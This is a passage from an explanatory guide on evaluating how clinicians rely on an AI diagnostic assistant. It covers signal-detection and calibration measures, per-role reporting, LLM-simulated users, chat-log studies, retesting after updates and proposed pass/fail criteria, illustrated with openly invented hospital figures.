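A hospital that used only the questionnaire would choose the argument, even though it did not improve doctors' decisions, because it led them to accept six more right suggestions but also six more wrong ones. The checks helped doctors tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Doctors did better than the 60% they got right before seeing any advice only when they had the checks.

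Counting how often people agree with the assistant would be no better than the questionnaire. Doctors who saw the checks accepted 68 suggestions and doctors who saw the suggestion alone accepted 70, and these similar totals hide a large improvement. Measuring only overreliance is also risky, because a screen that made people reject every suggestion would score perfectly. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance.

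Real experiments show similar patterns. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice that either merged several kinds of input or kept them separate. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with merged advice and 3.8 with separate advice. But they changed how often people followed advice by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. The gain in appropriate reliance therefore doesn't show that explanations helped people recognize bad advice.

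In the hotel experiment, highlighting the influential words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance hardly changed (71.9% without highlights, 69.5% with them). Average trust was also similar (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported relying more on the AI did follow its advice more often (r = 0.425), but their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

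The measures from Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 20 cases in which the doctor and the assistant were both wrong from the start, because nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the assistant. These cases matter a great deal to the hospital, since a cardiologist who already suspects a heart attack especially needs to see the line about kidney disease. The hospital should separately count how often an explanation leads the doctor to the right decision when both were initially wrong.

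### Separating judgement from willingness

An explanation can make people better at telling right from wrong advice, or more willing to accept advice of any quality. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which researchers originally developed for tasks like spotting a faint signal in noise, to separate these effects:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right advice accepted) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong advice accepted)

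c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(share of right advice accepted) + Φ⁻¹(share of wrong advice accepted)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better judgement, and a more negative c means doctors are more willing to accept suggestions. In the example, d′ is 0.35 with the suggestion alone, 0.47 with the argument and 0.94 with the checks, while c is −0.53, −0.94 and −0.52 respectively. The argument mainly made doctors more willing to accept suggestions, while the checks improved their judgement and barely changed their willingness.

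If each person sees only a few errors, someone may catch all of them, and Φ⁻¹ of 100% is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to the total. A doctor who catches four errors out of four then scores 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90%.

Greater willingness is not always bad. As *Beyond AI advice* points out, people who are poor at judging advice can still gain by accepting most of it, if the AI is more accurate than they are. The hospital can estimate the effect of each design at any level of reliability:

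expected accuracy = share right × acceptance of right advice + share wrong × rejection of wrong advice

For patients with kidney disease, the assistant was right in 22 of 40 past cases, or 55%. At that rate, doctors would be right 59% of the time with the argument and 68% with the checks. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, doctors would be right 82% of the time with the argument, 80% with the checks, and 90% if they accepted every answer. These estimates assume that people behave as they did in the test. False trust also depends on how often the assistant is wrong, so the hospital can't assume that the test's 46% will hold in daily work.

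Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, and in an emergency department they are not. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a rule for how suspicious a person should be:

threshold = (chance the output is right ÷ chance it is wrong) × (stake in a right output ÷ stake in a wrong output)

People should reject an output when the evidence is sufficiently more likely to come from a wrong output than from a right one. The threshold for this ratio is the odds that the output is right, multiplied by the stake in a right output and divided by the stake in a wrong one. Each stake is the value of handling that kind of output correctly plus the harm of handling it wrongly. Suppose a doctor uses an assistant that is right 90% of the time, and the stake in a wrong suggestion is three times the stake in a right one. The threshold is 9 × ⅓ = 3, so the doctor needs fairly strong evidence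 to reject a suggestion. If the assistant is right only 55% of the time for patients with kidney disease, the threshold for them is (0.55 ÷ 0.45) × ⅓, or about 0.4, so the doctor should reject a suggestion even if the evidence slightly favours it. On this view, people over-rely on an assistant when they require stronger evidence than the threshold before rejecting its output.

### Measuring confidence

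Participants should also state how confident they are in each final decision. Two measures compare their answers with the results:

calibration bias = average confidence − share of decisions that were right

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one

The AUC, which was 0.63 for the assistant's own confidence, can also show how well people's confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones.

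In the example, the doctors with the checks stated 90% confidence for 48 of their 66 correct decisions and 12 of their 34 wrong ones, and 60% for the rest. Their Brier score is (48 × 0.1² + 18 × 0.4² + 12 × 0.9² + 22 × 0.6²) ÷ 100 = 0.21, where lower is better. The other columns are calculated from similar invented answers.

| | Suggestion alone | With argument | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 75% | 82.5% | 78% |
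| Final decisions that were right | 56% | 56% | 66% |
| Calibration bias, in points | +19 | +26.5 | +12 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Doctors who read the argument had a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than they would have got by always saying "50%". Their AUC of 0.50 means that they were no surer of their right decisions than of their wrong ones. A bias of zero would not show that their confidence matched their accuracy, because overconfidence on some cases can cancel out underconfidence on others.

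### Reporting each role separately

An average can hide the fact that an explanation helps one group and harms another. Suppose nurses in the emergency department also use the screen, and the hospital counts how many wrong suggestions each role accepts:

| Role | Suggestion alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Nurses | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Both together | 55 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

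The explanation protects the cardiologists but misleads the nurses, perhaps because only the cardiologists can check its argument. These effects cancel out in the combined figure, so the explanation appears to do nothing. The hospital should give nurses a different version, or just the suggestion with its main limitation.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found some evidence of such a split. Explanations with examples led people to follow correct advice more often than feature-based explanations did, but people also kept their own correct answers less often than with no explanation. The benefit appeared only among high-ability participants, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. A significant effect in one group and none in another doesn't prove that the groups differ, so the hospital has to test the difference between roles directly.

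### What ratings can show

Ratings of clarity and satisfaction help designers find faults. If most patients call a sentence confusing, the designer should rewrite it, and if cardiologists find the screen irritating, they may stop using it. High ratings are much less informative. Lukassen and colleagues cite research by Shymanski and colleagues in which people were as satisfied with placebo explanations as with ones they could act on. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw only one explanation trusted it equally whether it was unfaithful or genuine.

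A question with a right answer, such as what will happen at 3:10, tests understanding better than "Was this clear?" does.

Longer outputs need finer scoring than "accepted" or "rejected" because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, an LLM's answer may be partly correct. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers while 77 people solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip. They then checked how much the errors had influenced what people submitted. A hospital could plant errors in an LLM-drafted discharge letter and count how many remain after the doctor edits it.

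Liu and colleagues also recorded clicks, scrolling and typing. People who relied too much tended to skip the task instructions and paste in whole sections. Some hesitated over an error and asked the chatbot about it but still accepted it, so a follow-up question doesn't guarantee that someone has caught an error. These findings are correlations from a group with an average age of 22, so a hospital shouldn't treat copying and pasting as proof of carelessness.

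### Simulated users

Using LLMs to simulate users would cost much less than recruiting 100 cardiologists. Wang and Hu (2026) tested this idea in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* by comparing LLMs with 50 people from an earlier experiment. Those people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the answers began with strong, moderate or weak expressions of certainty, which gave 15 reliance rates for the LLMs to match.

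The best model's simulated reliance rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Some models barely responded to the wording. When an answer in college mathematics began hesitantly, people relied on it 14.6% of the time, while Phi 3.5 mini did so 83.3% of the time. The smallest Qwen model never relied on any answer. The models also predicted the differences between subjects poorly. The best one was off by 8.3 points, compared with an expected 3.5 points for a repeat of the experiment with people. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have been more accurate, with an error of 4.6 points.

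*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reported a more favourable result with 14 models and five earlier studies of explanations. It tested only whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did. On a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), the average was 0.65 across all five studies and 0.67 for the study on reliance.

The two papers differ mainly because they gave the models different tasks. Kenny and colleagues compare an LLM to a badly adjusted thermometer, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if its error is about the same in both. In Wang and Hu's audit, for example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model ordered the 15 rates much as people did (0.87), although its rates were off by 30.9 points. Wang and Hu also used open, mostly older models, while Kenny and colleagues included recent commercial ones and compared explanations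 that differed a lot from one another.

The favourable result is limited evidence about reliance. The study compared only three conditions, and nine of the 14 models scored 0.5, meaning they swapped two neighbouring conditions. Random guessing would score at least 0.5 half of the time. The study also measured overall accuracy, not how often the models accepted wrong advice. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 simulated responses were usually enough to settle a model's ranking. Collecting more makes the ranking more stable but can't correct it if people would rank the explanations differently.

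Designers can use simulated users to compare ten early drafts and drop the least promising, but not to estimate how many wrong suggestions cardiologists will accept. The first use is close to what Kenny and colleagues recommend. The finding by Lukassen and colleagues that narratives hid bad forecasts may also not hold for people, since all of their readers were LLMs.

### Watching people use the system

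After launch, the hospital can study what users do when nobody has set them a task. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from two public collections. An LLM classified the replies as "checking" (asking for a source or confirmation), "challenging" (disputing or correcting the answer), or "accepting" (carrying on without checking or challenging).

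Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of 368,644 replies to answers they could check. The rate varied widely between conversations, and in a tenth of the longer ones, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than help with writing (5.2%). A hospital where users rarely question answers overall may still have a few doctors, or one kind of case, with constant trouble.

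Chat logs don't show whether someone clicked on a source, looked elsewhere, or privately doubted the answer. They also don't show whether the answer was right, so a low rate of questioning could mean a reliable system or careless users. Biswas and Lin counted only answers that got a reply, which leaves out people who gave up and closed the chat. Only one person checked the LLM's labels, agreeing with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, and nobody measured how many cases the LLM had missed.

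The hospital often learns the diagnosis later, so it can link each suggestion to the doctor's first answer, the final decision and the confirmed diagnosis, and then calculate the same rates as in the test. Some patients will go home without a confirmed diagnosis, and they may differ from the rest. A cardiologist should therefore review a random sample of all cases, including those where nothing seemed to go wrong.

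Reported incidents are worth reading but are a poor measure of how often harm occurs. Ibrahim and colleagues had three LLMs label 1,339 incidents from a public database and found that reports involving overreliance had increased as AI use spread. Such a database doesn't record how often people used these systems without harm.

### When an update calls for a new test

A test result applies to one version of the assistant, shown in one way to one group of people. Repeating the full test after every update would be too expensive, so the hospital can rerun its stored cases each time and repeat the test with people only when something relevant to them has changed.

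| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | Rerun the stored cases and compare suggestions, confidence and accuracy for each patient group |
| The assistant makes a new kind of error, or its accuracy changes for any group | Test again with cardiologists |
| The first layer has new content, wording or order | Test again with the people who read it |
| A new department or role starts using the system | Test with that group |
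| The supplier changes the model without notice | Remove the count of past patients until the hospital has rerun the cases |

Comparing the number of correct answers before and after an update won't show whether the assistant is making different errors. It might be right about 22 of the 40 patients with kidney disease both times, but have fixed six errors and made six new ones. Doctors who had learned to recognize the old errors could miss the new ones.

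The hospital may also need to test doctors' trust again after the assistant improves. If an update makes the assistant right about 34 of the 40, doctors who have spent a year doubting it may reject good suggestions. The new count on the screen should help, but the hospital needs to check that doctors notice it.

### Pass and fail criteria for the hospital

The hospital should set its criteria before it sees any results, so that nobody can choose the measure that makes the screen look best. The thresholds below are proposals that another hospital might set differently. Each role has to pass separately, and no particular level of trust is required.

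| Reader and measure | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists: wrong suggestions accepted | Fewer than with the suggestion alone, and the 95% interval excludes no difference | As many or more |
| Cardiologists: right suggestions accepted | The 95% interval rules out a fall of more than 10 points | A fall of more than 10 points |
| Cardiologists: confidence | AUC of at least 0.65, and a bias of no more than 10 points either way | AUC below 0.55, or a bias above 20 points |
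| Cardiologists: unstable patients | The decision to treat takes no longer than without the screen | The screen delays treatment |
| Volunteers reading as patients | All 60 say that they should stay for the blood result | Anyone thinks it is safe to leave |
| Auditors | They find at least three of four planted faults | They find fewer than two |

If all 60 volunteers understand the sentence, the hospital can be fairly sure that fewer than one in 20 readers will misunderstand it. With only 20 volunteers, that share could still be about one in seven, even if all of them understood.

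A result between pass and fail means the hospital should improve the screen or test more people. The invented checks from earlier would fall in this range. They cut the acceptance of wrong suggestions from 64% to 52%, but with only 50 wrong suggestions per group, the 95% interval for the change runs from a 31-point drop to a 7-point rise. Their calibration bias of 12 points also misses the target.
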